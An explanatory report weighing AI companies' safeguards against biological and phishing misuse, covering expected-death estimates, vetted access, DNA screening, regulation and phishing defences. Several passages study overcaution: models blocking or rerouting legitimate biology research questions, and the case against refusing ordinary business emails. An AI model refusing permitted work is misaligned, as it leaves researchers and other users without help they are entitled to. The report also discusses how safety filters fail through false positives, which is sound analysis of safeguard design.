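In Righetti's central estimate, a model able to coach people through planning and laboratory work would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If a new model has a 10% chance of being that capable, and its safeguards would prevent half of the harm, the safeguards save 600 expected lives a year. At a 1% chance, they save 60. Safeguards can therefore be justified even for a model that probably isn't dangerous.

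Refusing legitimate users may also lead to deaths, because some of them are working on medicines. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and switched them to a weaker model, Opus 5. In August 2026 Anthropic cut these switches by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and educational questions. Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. OpenAI likewise admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

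Neither company has published an estimate of how much research this delays. The loss is probably modest where a slightly weaker model can do the job. The best argument for acting early is that most refusals can be reversed within weeks, while a pandemic can't be reversed. That argument is stronger for a temporary block than for a permanent one.

The main weakness of the "we can't rule it out" standard is that a poor test makes it easier to meet. A trial with ten people can almost never rule out a dangerous effect, so a company could restrict a harmless model indefinitely by never running a better trial. Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 shows that a company can clear a model under this standard. The standard would be more convincing if companies also stated in advance what result would lead them to relax protections on a model they had already restricted.

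The same reasoning has spread to cybersecurity. Only days after seeing the test results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in its upcoming Astra model.

### Why Anthropic now argues for vetted access

Filters work best when a dangerous request looks different from a harmless one, which is often not the case in biology. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and Anthropic points out that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

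Even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones when malicious users are rare. Suppose scientists send a million dual-use requests, ten of them malicious, and a filter catches 99% of the malicious ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would stop nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 legitimate requests. Even a better filter couldn't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons scientist if both typed the same question.

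The filters did little to stop the venom and toxin projects that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026. Anthropic concluded that in such areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". It now argues that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only if it checks who the users are. It also wants to retain enough data to spot misuse afterwards, although in February it gave less priority to reviewing past conversations because it hadn't found the results useful enough.

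Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals a version of its models with looser biology filters. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI limits its specialised models to selected organisations that do legitimate research and have strong security. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier for OpenAI's mainline models.

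Vetting adds information that the text of a question lacks, but it has weaknesses. A scientist in a state weapons programme may have excellent credentials. Someone could steal an approved user's login, which Anthropic considers unlikely but not implausible. The risk grows with the number of approved users, and in February one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters. If 10,000 exempt users each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of misusing their access or having it stolen, the chance of at least one such event in a year would be about 10%. Granting access to institutions may also leave out independent researchers and small laboratories.

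Neither filters nor vetting can restrain people who run open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, on their own computers.

### Controls outside the model

Some controls work whichever model an attacker uses. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. These checks matter more as materials get easier to obtain. Anthropic notes that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have weakened a barrier that used to give some unplanned protection.

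University researchers warn that AI could design sequences that screening software doesn't recognise, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). A customer can also look for a supplier that doesn't screen, so voluntary screening protects much less than a universal rule would. The UK's 2024 guidance is voluntary. The United States tied screening to federal research funding in 2024, but an executive order in May 2025 required the rules to be revised. The European Commission proposed a legal duty to screen in December 2025.

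Governments also license the possession and export of many dangerous pathogens, toxins and chemicals. Because these rules control materials, better advice from a chatbot doesn't directly weaken them. They are less effective for organisms that people can find in nature or build from DNA. Other measures aim to reduce the harm from a successful attack. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, for instance, includes faster development of medical treatments and earlier warning of outbreaks.

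The law places fewer demands on developers than the companies' thresholds might suggest.

| Place | What developers of the most powerful models must do |
|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents, under the AI Act |
| California | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents, under the law known as SB 53 |
| United States, federal | Consult the government about risks only if they choose to |
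| United Kingdom | Give UK AISI access for testing by voluntary agreement |

The EU duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them. An official code of practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that companies should assess. But neither the EU nor California sets a level of uplift at which a company must hold back a model, so that decision still depends mostly on the companies' own thresholds.

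Bettelheim and Owens describe growing calls for the federal government to replace voluntary consultations with official reviews. They also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. The survey helps explain the political pressure, but because it measures opinion, it doesn't add to the trial evidence on uplift.

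### Why refusing to write emails is harder to justify

None of the thresholds in the table above concerns phishing, and OpenAI handles the risks of persuasion outside its framework. There are good reasons to treat phishing differently from weapons. A detailed request for weapons instructions has few innocent explanations, and a single successful attack could kill many people. A message asking someone to check an invoice is ordinary office work. Whether it is fraud depends on who sends it and where the link leads, and the model usually has no access to that information.

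Refusing to write a phishing email also achieves less, because the fraudster can copy an old template and get about as many clicks. A model that refused every request for a plausible business email would obstruct millions of people.

Anthropic's September report describes a company that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps. The profiles talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. The company's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the company made money from it. Anthropic could identify the fraud only by looking at the whole operation.

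Companies therefore have a better case for refusing openly fraudulent requests, such as one for a copy of a bank's login page that collects passwords, and for banning accounts whose overall activity looks like fraud. For everything else, defences on the recipient's side are more promising.

### Which defences against phishing have good evidence?

Staff training against phishing has had disappointing results. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation. Over eight months and ten test campaigns, trained staff were only slightly less likely than untrained staff to fall for simulated phishing emails. Training may still encourage people to report suspicious messages, but an organisation shouldn't rely on it to prevent clicks.

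**Phishing-resistant login** means using a physical security key or a passkey (a digital key stored on a phone or computer). The device checks the website's real address and won't log in to an imitation, so the user doesn't have to spot the fake. In 2018 Google told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring physical keys in early 2017. There was no control group, but the way the keys work is good reason to think they were responsible. These logins can't stop an employee from sending money to a criminal. Anthropic describes spies who abused genuine sign-in pages instead of building fake ones, so organisations also need to limit which sign-in methods they accept.

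**Payment checks** guard against fraud that a secure login doesn't prevent. An employee who gets new bank details phones the supplier on a number already on file, and a second person approves large transfers. A call to the real supplier can expose a fraudulent email however well it is written, but no trial has measured how much money these checks save. If a fraudulent payment goes through, banks can sometimes still freeze the money. The FBI helped to freeze 58% of the money in the cases it pursued in 2025.

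**Publishing less personal data** should make it harder to tailor phishing emails, but no trial has tested this. Going by the click rates in the German field trial, clicks would fall by at most about 40% if attackers had to send generic emails instead of personalised ones. The drop would probably be smaller, because attackers can also use stolen data and universities need to list their staff. Francia and colleagues' results suggest that organisations should first hide details of coworkers and current projects.

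**Using language models to detect phishing** looks promising. Heiding and colleagues asked five models to judge the intent behind emails, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised well over 90% of the phishing with few false alarms. It also caught some messages that people had considered harmless. By comparison, the German university's ordinary filter missed nearly all of the test emails.

False alarms matter more at the scale of a whole organisation. If 1,000 out of a million emails are phishing, a model that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would flag 950 phishing emails and about 5,000 legitimate ones. That would be too many legitimate emails to delete automatically, but a warning banner or a disabled link would inconvenience their recipients very little. Unlike a chatbot asked to write an email, a detector can also check the sender's address and the link's destination.
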